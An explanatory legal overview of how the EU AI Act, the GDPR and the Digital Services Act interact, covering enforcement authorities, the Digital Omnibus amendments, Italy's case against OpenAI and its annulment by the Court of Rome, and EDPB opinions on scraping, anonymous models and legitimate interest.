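# How the EU AI Act interacts with the GDPR, the Digital Services Act and data protection regulators

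## How the three laws fit together and who enforces them

The European Union regulates generative AI, software that produces text, images or sound on request, through several laws. A chatbot such as ChatGPT falls under at least three: the AI Act of 2024, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) of 2016 and the Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022. All three are EU regulations, so they bind companies directly in every member state. But they protect different things and place duties on different actors, and different authorities enforce them. A company can therefore comply fully with one and still break another.

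### What each law covers

The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) works like product-safety law. It prohibits a few practices, sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" AI systems such as those that screen job applicants or score borrowers, and places separate duties on the makers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and be built into many products. Most duties fall on providers and deployers. A provider develops or commissions a system or model and puts it on the market under its own name, and a deployer uses a system for anything other than private purposes. Under the scope rules in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the Act, providers and deployers based outside the EU are also covered if their system's output is used inside it. National market surveillance authorities enforce the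 rules for most systems, and the European Commission's AI Office enforces those for general-purpose models. Governments have been slow to set up national enforcement. In April 2026, the Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* listed contact points for only eight of the 27 member states, three of them provisional, although the deadline for naming authorities had passed in August 2025.

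The GDPR (Regulation (EU) 2016/679) governs the use of personal data, meaning any information about an identified or identifiable living person. This includes a name in a training set or an unsigned forum post that someone could trace to its writer. The main duties fall on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to use the data. Every use needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6, which include consent, the performance of a contract and a legal obligation. The GDPR also bans the use of special category data, which covers matters such as health, religion, politics, ethnic origin and sexual orientation, unless an exception in Article 9 applies.

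AI developers most often rely on legitimate interest as their legal basis because it requires no consent. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the national data protection authorities agree common positions, restates the test in its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026). The test has three conditions, all of which must be met. First, the controller or a third party must pursue a legitimate interest, which in practice means one that is lawful and specific rather than speculative. Second, using the personal data must be necessary for that interest, so the basis fails if a less intrusive method would do. Third, the interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh that interest. Safeguards count in this last step, the balancing test, so a developer that leaves out certain kinds of data has a better case than one that takes everything.

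National data protection authorities enforce the GDPR. In cross-border cases, the one-stop-shop rule gives the lead to the authority in the country where the company has its main EU establishment. The lead authority shares its draft decision with the other authorities concerned and has to deal with their objections. If they cannot agree, the EDPB decides. A company with no establishment in the EU has no lead authority, and any national authority may act against it. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) leads on many American technology companies because their European headquarters are in Dublin. The DPC's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) reviews five years of its work on AI.

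The DSA (Regulation (EU) 2022/2065) covers online intermediaries such as hosting services, social networks, marketplaces and search engines. Its strictest duties apply to very large online platforms and search engines, which are services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU that the Commission has designated. They must assess and reduce systemic risks, such as the spread of illegal content, and undergo independent audits. The Commission supervises these duties itself, while national authorities handle most of the rest. The AI Act also uses the term "systemic risk", but to mean large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. The DSA overlaps with data protection law too. According to the EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), a platform that finds a systemic risk under the DSA will probably also have to carry out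 a data protection impact assessment.

### The AI Act leaves the GDPR intact

The main rule, in Article 2(7) of the AI Act, is that EU data protection law applies to any personal data that companies process in connection with the Act, and that the Act "shall not affect" the GDPR. The current wording comes from the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The rule has two exceptions, Article 4a on correcting bias and Article 59 on re-using personal data for certain public-interest projects in regulatory sandboxes, which are test environments under official supervision.

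A high-risk system that passes its conformity assessment may still run on unlawfully collected data, and a lawful data set does not show that a system is accurate or that a competent human oversees it. Under Recital 63, part of the AI Act's explanatory preamble, a company cannot cite the Act as its legal basis for using personal data unless a specific provision supplies one.

In *EU AI Act* (2026), Müge Fazlioglu of the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, attributes the friction between the AI Act and the GDPR to their different logics. Fazlioglu describes the AI Act as product-safety regulation with a concern for individual rights, whereas the GDPR directly enshrines such rights. The two laws also define roles differently. A bank that buys a scoring tool is a deployer under the AI Act and a controller under the GDPR. The vendor is the tool's provider under the AI Act, and normally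 also a controller under the GDPR for the personal data it used in training. Companies have wanted official guidance on how the two laws fit together. The EDPB and the Commission have been working on joint guidelines, but had not published them by June 2026.

### Where the two laws meet, article by article

Bias correction is the one area where the AI Act clearly allows something the GDPR prohibits. To find out whether a lending model disadvantages an ethnic minority, a company usually has to know which applicants belong to that minority, and ethnicity is special category data. Article 10(5) of the original Act allowed providers of high-risk systems to use such data for this purpose. The European Parliament and Council replaced that paragraph with a broader provision, Article 4a. Deployers of high-risk systems may now also use the exception, as may providers and deployers of all other AI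 systems and models, provided that the suspected bias is likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination.

A company may use sensitive data only when this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. It must limit re-use, pseudonymise the data (replace names with codes, for example), and control and document access. It may not pass the data to anyone else. It must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first, and record why other data would not have worked. These conditions apply in addition to the GDPR, so on a cautious reading the company still needs a legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR. Moving the exception from Article 10(5) to Article 4a also made it available sooner. Companies have been able to use Article 4a since the summer of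 2026, whereas the same amending law postponed the high-risk requirements, which had included Article 10(5), to the end of 2027 at the earliest.

Impact assessments overlap less neatly. Under Article 35 of the GDPR, a controller must carry out a data protection impact assessment before processing likely to put people's rights at high risk. Article 27 of the AI Act adds a fundamental rights impact assessment for certain deployers, mainly public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of credit-scoring or life and health insurance systems. This assessment covers who will be affected, what harm they might suffer, how humans will oversee the system and what the deployer will do if things go wrong. It extends to rights, such as non-discrimination, that are not necessarily linked to data. Under the amended Article 27(4), a deployer may cross-refer to its data protection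 assessment or copy in the relevant parts, but must still fill any gaps.

For general-purpose models, the AI Act and the GDPR overlap mainly at Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act, which requires providers to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content they used for training, following a template from the AI Office. The summary describes sources in bulk and is most useful to copyright holders. A blogger could not learn from it whether the developer had scraped her blog. The GDPR requires developers to inform each person whose data they use, although the EDPB accepts that they may not have to contact people individually where this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. In such cases, a good public summary may help a company explain its use of the data, but it does not by itself fulfil the GDPR duty.

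The AI Act and the GDPR both give people a right to an explanation of certain decisions, but under different conditions. Article 22 of the GDPR protects people against decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Where an exception allows such a decision, the person can generally demand human review. Article 15 entitles them to meaningful information about the logic involved. The Court of Justice of the EU has interpreted these provisions broadly. In SCHUFA (2023), a case about a German credit agency, it held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score. In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (2025), it held that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data, and that providing a complex formula is not enough.

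Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to a clear explanation of a high-risk AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It also covers final decisions that a human makes with the system's help, which Article 22 of the GDPR often does not cover. But it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so it fills gaps in the GDPR.

### What data protection authorities do under the AI Act

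Data protection authorities keep all their GDPR powers over AI, and the AI Act gives some of them market surveillance duties too. Paragraph 8 of *Article 74*, as published by the European Commission, covers high-risk systems for law enforcement, migration and border control, justice and democratic processes, along with biometric systems in those fields. Member states must assign market surveillance of these systems either to their data protection authority or to another body that meets the same conditions of independence. In a 2024 statement quoted in the blog post *Responsible authorities for the enforcement of the AI Act on national level* (2024), the EDPB recommended that governments choose data protection authorities for these systems and consider them for most other high-risk uses. Of the eight contact points on the Commission's list in April 2026, only Luxembourg's was a data protection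 authority.

Elsewhere a data protection authority has to use Article 77, which lets national bodies that protect fundamental rights demand documentation companies keep under the Act when those bodies need it for their mandate. Since July 2026 these requests have gone to the market surveillance authority, which must obtain the material from the company where necessary and without undue delay. The two authorities must also assist each other. A data protection authority can still go directly to the company under the GDPR, because the amended article doesn't affect existing powers. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which already oversees how the EU's own institutions use personal data, is also their market surveillance authority and can fine them.

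### The Digital Omnibus on AI

The Commission proposed the amendments on 19 November 2025 (Council of the EU, 2026). Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, and the Council followed on 29 June. The amendments entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

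Supervision has shifted towards Brussels. The AI Office now has exclusive competence under the AI Act over systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group, as ChatGPT and most of its rivals are. It also supervises AI systems that are, or are part of, a designated very large platform or search engine. Exceptions include regulated products, critical infrastructure, law enforcement and much of finance. The AI Office can inspect premises, order access to systems and impose fines. A national authority that suspects a breach can ask it to act, and the Office must say within four months whether it will.

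None of this transfers GDPR cases to the Commission, but it may make cooperation harder. Under the new Article 75a, the AI Office may use information it collects with these powers only for AI Act purposes, and it is not obvious how that restriction fits with the access that data protection authorities have under Article 77.

The Commission argued that the package was needed because the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late, many governments had not set up their authorities, and applying the rules on time would have raised costs before the system to support them was working. In their Joint Opinion 1/2026 of 20 January, the EDPB and the EDPS supported simplification but objected to much of the detail. They called for a strict necessity test for using sensitive data to correct bias. They opposed dropping the registration of systems that fall within a high-risk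 category but that the provider considers harmless, because this would reward companies for declaring themselves exempt. They also wanted companies to keep their duty to train staff in AI, and worried about how a delay would affect people's rights.

The European Parliament and Council accepted some of what the two data protection bodies wanted. They wrote strict necessity into Article 4a and kept a slimmer version of the registration duty. Companies must still support the AI literacy of their staff, though they need not guarantee any particular level. The legislators did not accept the two bodies' position on the delay. The Commission was right that the system was not ready, but the delay means that people whom an algorithm scores for credit or a job must rely mainly on the GDPR and anti-discrimination law for another 16 months.

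### An example: a bank that scores loan applicants

For example, a bank with a worldwide annual turnover of 2 billion euros might buy a system to score individuals who apply for loans. Credit scoring is a high-risk use under Annex III. The bank is the deployer of the system and the controller of the applicants' data.

The bank must carry out two assessments. The data protection impact assessment is due now, before the bank processes any applicant's data, because credit scoring is a systematic automated evaluation with serious consequences for people. If high risks remain despite its safeguards, the bank must consult the data protection authority before it starts processing. The fundamental rights impact assessment becomes compulsory on 2 December 2027. The law firm Freshfields notes that deployers of credit-scoring systems must complete it before first use and update it later. However, the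 amended Article 111 exempts systems already on the market before that date from the high-risk rules until their design changes significantly.

The bank's data protection authority supervises it under the GDPR, and the national financial supervisor does so under the AI Act unless the member state has picked another body for that role. The AI Office does not supervise the bank here, even if it supervises the vendor because the vendor built both the tool and the underlying model. The DSA does not apply because a lender's application form is not an online platform.

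| Duty of the bank | Applies from | Regulator | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection impact assessment (GDPR Art. 35) | Already applies | Data protection authority | €40 million (2%) |
| Legal basis, access, automated decisions (GDPR Arts. 6, 15, 22) | Already applies | Data protection authority | €80 million (4%) |
| Human oversight, monitoring and other deployer duties (AI Act Art. 26) | 2 December 2027 | Financial supervisor | €60 million (3%) |
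| Fundamental rights impact assessment (AI Act Art. 27) | 2 December 2027 | Financial supervisor | Depends on national law |
| Explanation of the decision (AI Act Art. 86) | Formally 2 August 2026; in practice with the high-risk rules | Financial supervisor | Depends on national law |

The percentages refer to worldwide turnover. Each law also has a fixed ceiling, which applies only if it is higher than the percentage. This is 20 million euros for the most serious GDPR breaches and 15 million for most duties under the AI Act, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*. A prohibited practice would expose the bank to a fine of up to 7%, or 140 million euros. The fine for skipping the fundamental rights assessment depends on national law, because Article 27 is not on the list of duties that carry the 3% ceiling. Both regulators could act over the same faulty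 scoring system, but the financial supervisor would have to take into account any fine the data protection authority had already imposed for the same conduct.

### The separate proposal to change the GDPR

A second omnibus, which the Commission proposed on the same day but which is not yet law, would amend the GDPR. A Council of the EU working document lists the two changes that matter most for AI. A new Article 88c would confirm legitimate interest as a ground for developing and operating AI systems, and a new exception in Article 9 would permit some processing of special category data in that context.

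The member states have changed their minds about Article 88c. In April 2026, Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported a compromise draft that rejected it outright. On 21 October 2026, governments agreed a negotiating position that includes an article on AI and legitimate interest (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Developers could then use personal data without consent on that basis, which many already do on contested legal ground, according to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). The governments kept the GDPR's existing definition of personal data, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

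How much the new article would change depends on how much of the balancing test survives the negotiations. In *AI*, the privacy group noyb, which often files complaints against technology companies, calls the Council's position "digital expropriation" and says it has massive loopholes. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, also describes it as weakening data protection. Parliament will probably not settle its position before February 2027, and it cannot begin negotiating a final text with the Council and the Commission until it does.

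## Italy's case against ChatGPT and the European taskforce

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, told OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, to stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their conversations and to choose between consent and legitimate interest. OpenAI switched to legitimate interest in April 2023. During the case, which lasted three years, the Garante also briefly forced ChatGPT out of Italy and later fined OpenAI 15 million euros. A court then annulled the fine without deciding whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR.

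### From the data breach to the fine

On 20 March 2023, a bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI confirmed that they could also have seen names, email addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of subscribers' credit cards. The Garante opened an investigation after reading press reports and soon widened it beyond the bug. According to the decision that closed the case, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the Garante suspected that OpenAI had not properly told people how it used their data, had no legal basis for training on that data, and generated false information about people. OpenAI also had no age check, although it offered the service only to people over 13.

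On 30 March, the Garante issued an emergency order restricting OpenAI's use of the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline there. The company offered to cooperate, and the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set nine conditions for suspending the order. OpenAI had to publish a privacy notice that also covered people who had never used ChatGPT but whose data it had trained on. It had to let users and non-users object to the use of their data for training, and it had to correct false information about them or, where that was technically impossible, delete their data. Other conditions included an age gate, a plan for proper age verification and a public information campaign.

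OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met the first seven conditions, and ChatGPT returned to Italy. The age gate relied on users typing in their date of birth, so in September the company chose an outside firm, Yoti, to check identity documents or estimate ages from selfies. For the campaign, OpenAI had placed notices in two newspapers and arranged an interview in one of them by the 15 May deadline. The Garante objected that OpenAI had not agreed the content with it in advance, as the order required. It also found a later proposal for television and radio messages disappointing.

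The Garante opened formal proceedings on 26 January 2024, adopted Decision 755 on 2 November and announced it that December. As the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the Court of Rome, summarised the decision, the Garante found that OpenAI had:

- failed to notify it of the March 2023 breach (Article 33 of the GDPR);
- failed to prove that it had identified a legal basis for training before it started (Articles 5(2) and 6);
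- given people inadequate information in its privacy policy (Articles 5(1)(a), 12 and 13);
- launched ChatGPT without a way to verify users' ages (Articles 24 and 25(1));
- not carried out the information campaign (Article 83(5)(e)).

The Garante's finding on legal basis concerned timing and proof, and did not rule out legitimate interest as a basis for AI training. OpenAI's first draft of a data protection impact assessment was dated 24 February 2023, almost three months after ChatGPT's launch. The court's list of breaches does not include false statements about real people, one of the Garante's original concerns, although Chiara (2025) includes the accuracy principle among the breaches.

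Besides the fine, the Garante (2024) ordered a new six-month information campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet. OpenAI's challenge to the decision automatically suspended the campaign. On 21 March 2025 the court also suspended the fine, on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount.

### The taskforce and its report

When the Garante stepped in, OpenAI had no establishment in the EU, so every national authority could open its own case and reach its own conclusions. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), authorities in Spain, France, Poland and several German states began investigations. The Polish investigation followed a complaint by security researcher Lukasz Olejnik that ChatGPT had invented details of his life. The EDPB set up a taskforce in April 2023 so the authorities could coordinate.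 The taskforce had no power to decide the cases, and the EDPB's *Report of the work undertaken by the ChatGPT Taskforce* (23 May 2024) contains only preliminary views.

The taskforce divided the processing into five stages: collecting training data, by scraping (automated copying from websites) or other means; preparing and filtering the data; training the model; handling prompts and producing outputs; and training on the prompts. This helps because a company may have a good legal basis for one stage and a poor one for another. A user who types a question at least knows that OpenAI will receive it, but someone whose old forum post ends up in a training set usually doesn't know.

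OpenAI relied on legitimate interest as its legal basis for using scraped data. The taskforce did not reject this, but it gave great weight to safeguards such as setting precise collection criteria, excluding sources like public social media profiles, and deleting or anonymising personal data before training. DailyAI reported that the taskforce required OpenAI to prove that such measures work. The taskforce also wanted OpenAI to tell users clearly that it might train on their prompts. OpenAI could not use its terms and conditions to make users responsible for GDPR compliance, since anyone who opens a chatbot to the public must expect people to enter personal data.

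The GDPR bans the use of special category (sensitive) data unless an exception applies. One exception covers data that the person has "manifestly made public". The taskforce stressed that public availability is not enough, and that the person must have intended, through a clear affirmative act, to make the information available to everyone. A news story about someone's illness is public, for example, but the patient may never have wanted it to be. The taskforce accepted that a developer can hardly check this case by case across a large scraped data set, and recommended filtering. But filters miss some sensitive data, and the taskforce did not identify an exception for what remains.

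The taskforce noted that ChatGPT generates probable text and can make things up, while users are likely to believe what it says about people. Warnings help users avoid misreading the output, but the taskforce considered them "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle", as Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB* (2024) reported. OpenAI suggested that people ask for deletion when it could not correct an error. The taskforce's general position was that "technical impossibility cannot be invoked to justify non-compliance". The Garante had been more lenient in April 2023, when it expressly allowed deletion where correction was technically impossible. The taskforce's position is easier to defend as law than to apply, because the taskforce did not explain how a developer should correct a single fact inside a trained model.

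### The 2026 draft guidelines on scraping

The EDPB returned to the subject of scraping in its draft Guidelines 03/2026, adopted on 7 July 2026. They cover private companies that scrape the web for generative AI, hire someone else to do it or reuse a data set scraped by another organisation. The EDPB describes steps to limit the amount of personal data. Before collecting anything, a company could consider synthetic data, define precise criteria, map and inventory the data, and filter out certain categories. It could also avoid websites whose structure means they hold certain types of data. After collection, it could filter the text for recognisable patterns, replace real data with synthetic data where feasible, and anonymise or pseudonymise the rest.

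The list of sources to exclude also includes websites that clearly oppose scraping. This gives a site operator's refusal some weight in data protection law, even though the data may belong to other people, such as the members of a forum. The EDPB presents exclusion as one possible measure, so scraping such a site is not automatically unlawful, but a developer that ignores the refusal will probably find it harder to show that it collected only what it needed.

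Whether a company must inform people individually depends on how it designs the scraping. A company that crawls much of the web can more easily claim the exemption for disproportionate effort than one that targets a few hundred professional profiles. But broader scraping also makes it harder to argue that all the data were necessary.

The draft also partly addresses the problem of leftover sensitive data. In GC and Others (2019), a case about search engines, the Court of Justice held that the ban on using special category data applies to a search engine operator only within its responsibilities, powers and capabilities. The EDPB thinks this reasoning can be relevant to sensitive data that a developer collects incidentally despite measures to prevent their collection and spread, though each developer would have to check whether the reasoning fits its own case. The analogy is weak because a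 developer may be unable to remove a fact from a finished model, whereas a search engine can remove a link on request. The consultation on the draft closed on 30 October 2026.

### Why the Court of Rome annulled the fine

On 18 March 2026, the Tribunale di Roma annulled Decision 755 in full. OpenAI had raised ten grounds. The judge, Damiana Colla, upheld the first, that the Garante no longer had competence over the case, and did not examine the other nine.

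OpenAI had created an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023. According to ITPro's *OpenAI's Irish data processing move could ward off regulatory scrutiny*, OpenAI told users that this subsidiary would become the controller for people in the European Economic Area on 15 February 2024. On that date, Ireland's DPC formally recognised the subsidiary as OpenAI's establishment in the EU. The GDPR does not explicitly state what happens to a pending case when a company gains an EU establishment, so the judge turned to the EDPB's Opinion 8/2019. Under that opinion, a company that gains an EU establishment before the final decision in a case benefits from the one-stop-shop, and the case passes to the new lead authority. The opinion does not bind courts, but the judge treated it as an authoritative guide. She held that the Garante had lawfully opened its proceedings in January 2024 but should have transferred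 them to Ireland in February, and that by November it had no power to fine OpenAI.

The Garante argued that it only had to send Ireland the material on continuing infringements, which it had done, and could keep the infringements that had ended before February 2024, such as the failure to report the data breach. It cited the EDPB's statement that the opinion "mainly" concerned continuing infringements. The judge replied that "mainly" does not mean "only". She also objected that the Garante's approach could split one case between two authorities and would make competence depend on the nature of each infringement, which a court cannot settle without first examining the merits. The GDPR lets other authorities act in purely local cases, in emergencies or when the lead authority declines a case, but none of these exceptions applied.

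The judge decided the case on competence, so she made no finding on the breach notification, the legal basis or the age checks. The law firm ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) describes the result as a procedural defeat that in practice amounts to a defeat on the merits.

The taskforce's view of which authority was competent was closer to the Garante's. In May 2024, three months after the DPC had recognised the Irish establishment, the taskforce still described the national investigations as ongoing. In a footnote quoted by the Cross-Border Data Forum, it noted that pending proceedings on infringements of a "continuing or continuous nature" should go to the lead authority. This suggests that authorities could keep cases about conduct that had already ended, though a footnote in a preliminary report is weak evidence. Other authorities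 had sent their files on OpenAI to Ireland, which the judge took as confirmation of her reading.

### A gap in enforcement, or the rules as written?

*Establish, Then Escape?* (Christakis and Monga, 2026) criticises the court for explaining why the Garante had lost competence but not how the DPC could have gained it over conduct that ended before the Irish establishment existed. If the DPC did not gain it, no authority can act. The clearest example is the data breach, which OpenAI had to report within 72 hours. That deadline expired around 23 March 2023, the day before OpenAI created its Irish subsidiary. Christakis and Monga also point to DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot provider with no EU establishment that a dozen European authorities are investigating. On the court's reasoning, DeepSeek could end every pending national case by setting up an EU establishment shortly before one of those authorities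 issued a fine. The paper suggests that the Court of Justice may have to settle the question. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* presents OpenAI's sequence of events as a playbook for any company outside the EU.

The court's reading can be defended because the one-stop-shop exists to give a company a single regulator, and a fixed cut-off makes it clear which one. The Garante would still have had a role after a transfer, since it could have passed on its evidence and objected to Ireland's draft decision. The timing also does not show that OpenAI created the subsidiary to escape the ban, because it did so six days before the Garante imposed it. The court's rule is workable if the lead authority takes over the whole case, but the judge did not establish whether Ireland could do so. If Ireland cannot, the rule gives companies a strong incentive to move.

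### Ireland, the appeal and other fines

No formal Irish inquiry into OpenAI was publicly known by early December 2026. The Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) describes one small case that did reach a conclusion. A person in the Netherlands had asked OpenAI for all the personal data it had used to train its models. In October 2023 they complained about the answer to the Dutch authority, which passed the complaint to Ireland in April 2024. OpenAI explained that its training data had no index of individuals, so it could search for a specific identifier such as an email address but could not find every passage about a person. It found no trace of the complainant's email address and promised to filter their verified data out of future training. The DPC closed the case in May 2025 after the complainant did not reply to its last message. It did not rule on whether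 such a search satisfies the right of access.

The Data Protection Commission (DPC) prefers to negotiate with companies before they launch products, which can produce results quickly. In *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026), published on 4 December, it announced that several technology companies, which it did not name, had dropped plans to train AI on private messages that their agents could access. Such commitments may protect people in future, but they do not settle whether OpenAI's conduct in 2022 and 2023 was lawful.

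The Garante has described its removal of Decision 755 from its website as temporary. It could have appealed to Italy's supreme court, the Corte di Cassazione, but no appeal had become public by early December 2026.

The Garante has fined at least two generative AI companies besides OpenAI, so Christakis and Monga are right to call the OpenAI fine the only one ever imposed under the GDPR on a generative AI launch only if "launch" is read narrowly. In April 2025 the Garante fined Luka, the American maker of the companion chatbot Replika, 5 million euros and opened a new investigation into how the company trained its model. Luka has challenged the fine in court, according to the Garante. In July 2026 the Garante fined Character Technologies, whose Character.AI service lets users talk to invented characters, 158,000 euros, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority fined Character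 Technologies EUR 158'000* (2026). Multiplayer.it's *Il Garante della Privacy multa Character.AI per violazioni nella protezione dei dati* reports that the company was late in completing its impact assessment and appointing an EU representative, and that the Garante also found fault with its age checks. Only companies without an EU establishment need such a representative, so the Garante had no lead authority to defer to. Opening an Irish office now would not undo the fine under the Court of Rome's cut-off, because the Garante has already made its decision.

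## The EDPB's opinion on AI models and Meta's training on European users' posts

In March 2024, Meta told Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) that it planned to train its large language model on public posts by adults on Facebook and Instagram across Europe. On 6 June, noyb filed complaints in 11 countries and asked the authorities there to use their emergency powers. The DPC had already raised its own concerns, and Meta paused the plan that month, according to the *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025). The national authorities had no common position on how the GDPR applies to AI models, so on 4 September the DPC asked the EDPB a set of general questions. The EDPB answered in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), adopted on 17 December, which explained what authorities should examine when they investigate a model but did not rule on Meta's plan.

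### Does a model contain personal data?

A language model consists of numerical parameters, which the developer adjusts during training until the model predicts text well. It does not store its training text as a collection of documents. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that the parameters are not information about anyone, so the GDPR covers the training and the outputs but not the model itself. If this is correct, a company that only stores a copy of a model holds no personal data.

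The EDPB rejected this as a general rule. A model's parameters can retain personal information in mathematical form, and users can sometimes get it out, deliberately or by accident. According to *AI hot mess*, by the law professor Paulina Jo Pesch, researchers have extracted training data from GPT-2, Llama, Claude and other models, including people's contact details. The EDPB left authorities to assess each model separately. It ruled out anonymity only for models designed to provide personal data from their training, such as one tuned on a person's recordings to imitate their voice.

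To pass the test, all other models must meet two conditions for every person whose data the developer used. The likelihood that someone could extract the person's data directly from the model must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood of obtaining it through queries. The authority has to consider any means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, the time and the available technology. "Anyone else" includes people who were never supposed to have access. A model may therefore pass if only a company's own employees can use it, but fail if anyone can download it.

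A developer that claims its model is anonymous has to prove it. The EDPB suggests that authorities look at:

- how the developer chose its sources and what personal data it filtered out before training;
- whether it used training methods that limit memorisation, such as differential privacy, which adds statistical noise so that no one person's data has much effect on the model;
- audits and code reviews that check whether the developer built the model as planned;
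- tests against known attacks, such as membership inference (working out whether someone's data were in the training set) and model inversion (reconstructing training data from the model), with details of who ran them and how;
- documents such as the impact assessment, the data protection officer's advice and the analysis of likely attackers.

No item on the list is decisive. A successful test shows only that the model resists the attacks the developer tried, and an output filter does not stop someone who has the model's parameters. If the authority finds the documents unconvincing, it can conclude that the developer has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance. Few developers of large general-purpose models are likely to meet this standard, because they would have to meet it for each of the millions of people in their training data.

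### The 2026 draft guidelines on anonymisation

The opinion relied on guidance from 2014. The EDPB adopted a draft replacement, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), on 7 July 2026. The law firm Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) describes the draft's approach as "relative", in line with the Court of Justice's ruling in EDPS v SRB. Under this approach, the same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another, depending on what each can realistically do with them.

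Under the draft, data are safely anonymous if they contain no combination of details unique to one person, cannot be linked to other data about the same person, and do not allow anyone to infer anything specific and meaningful about an individual. Data that fail one of these three criteria need further analysis but may still be anonymous. The inference criterion matters most for AI models, which rarely contain separate records. A user might learn something new about someone by prompting a model with what they already know about that person.

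The EDPB proposes a test for whether a model's correct guess about a person shows that the model contains information about them. Suppose a chatbot states that a named man has diabetes. The developer could compare the model with a version trained without his data. If both versions make the inference equally well, it comes from general patterns, such as how common diabetes is at his age. If only the original model can make it, the model contains information about him. The comparison is sound in principle, but no developer can retrain a large model for each person in the data. The draft allows other kinds of proof, such as tracing how the model reached its answer, though this is also difficult with a neural network.

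The relative approach could help companies that use other developers' models, since they may have fewer ways of identifying people than the developer. But if a company is reasonably likely to pass the data to someone who may be able to identify people, the data count as personal for the company too. A contract that forbids extraction can support technical safeguards but cannot replace them. The EDPB also expects AI agents to make re-identification easier, so a model that is anonymous today may not remain so. The consultation closed on 30 October 2026, according to the EDPB.

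### Legitimate interest, step by step

The EDPB accepted in its 2024 opinion that legitimate interest can be a legal basis for training a model and for using it. The first of the three conditions is the easiest to meet, since developing a chatbot to assist users or a system to detect fraud can be a legitimate interest.

A developer fails the necessity test if it could achieve its purpose with a model that involves no personal data. If it could not, the amount of personal data it uses must still be proportionate. Safeguards that make people harder to identify can improve the developer's case, even if the model is still not anonymous.

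In the balancing test, authorities weigh the benefits of the model against the risks to people. The risks include identity theft and damage to someone's reputation. People may also censor themselves if they believe that companies collect everything they write online. Financial and location data weigh more heavily than most other data, even though they are not special category data.

Much depends on what people could reasonably expect. Relevant factors include whether the data were public, where the developer found them, what privacy settings the website offered and whether the person had any relationship with the developer. Some people do not know that their data are online, and a sentence in a privacy policy does not by itself create an expectation. Recital 47 of the GDPR refers to what people could expect when a company collected their data, which is awkward for Meta because someone who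 commented publicly on Facebook in 2012 could hardly have foreseen that it would train a language model on the comment. But Meta can notify its users directly, which a company that scrapes the web usually cannot do.

If people's interests seem to outweigh the developer's, the developer can try to restore the balance with mitigating measures. But measures that the GDPR requires anyway do not count. The EDPB's examples of measures that can go further include:

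- letting people opt out before training without giving a reason, whereas Article 21 of the GDPR requires grounds relating to their particular situation;
- waiting for a reasonable time between collecting the data and using them, so that people can exercise their rights;
- deleting data on request even where the GDPR does not require it;
- replacing names and email addresses in the training data with invented ones;
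- letting people report that a model has reproduced their data.

### What happens if the training was unlawful?

If a developer trains a language model on millions of forum posts without a valid legal basis, and the model retains some of the personal data, the consequences depend on what happens next.

If the developer launches its own chatbot with the model, the authority can fine the developer, restrict its use of the data or order it to delete the posts it collected unlawfully. Where that is not possible, the authority can order the deletion of the whole data set or even the model, if proportionate. It should consider whether retraining could fix the problem. Unlawful training does not automatically make the chatbot unlawful, but it counts against the developer in the balancing test if the developer relies on legitimate interest to run the chatbot.

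If an insurer licenses the model for its customer service, the insurer is responsible for its own use of the personal data in it. It must make an appropriate check that the developer did not train the model unlawfully. At a minimum, it should ask where the data came from and whether an authority or court has found an infringement. The greater the risk to the people in the training data, the more thorough the check must be. For high-risk AI systems, the AI Act requires a declaration that covers compliance with data protection law, but the insurer cannot treat it as conclusive.

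If the developer first makes the model truly anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to the model's operation, and the unlawful training should not affect it. The GDPR still covers personal data that customers type into the chatbot, but the authority judges that processing separately. The authority can still punish the developer for the original training, but the developer may be able to keep a valuable model built with data it had no right to use. Whether that is worth the risk depends on the size of the fine and whether the authority orders the model's deletion.

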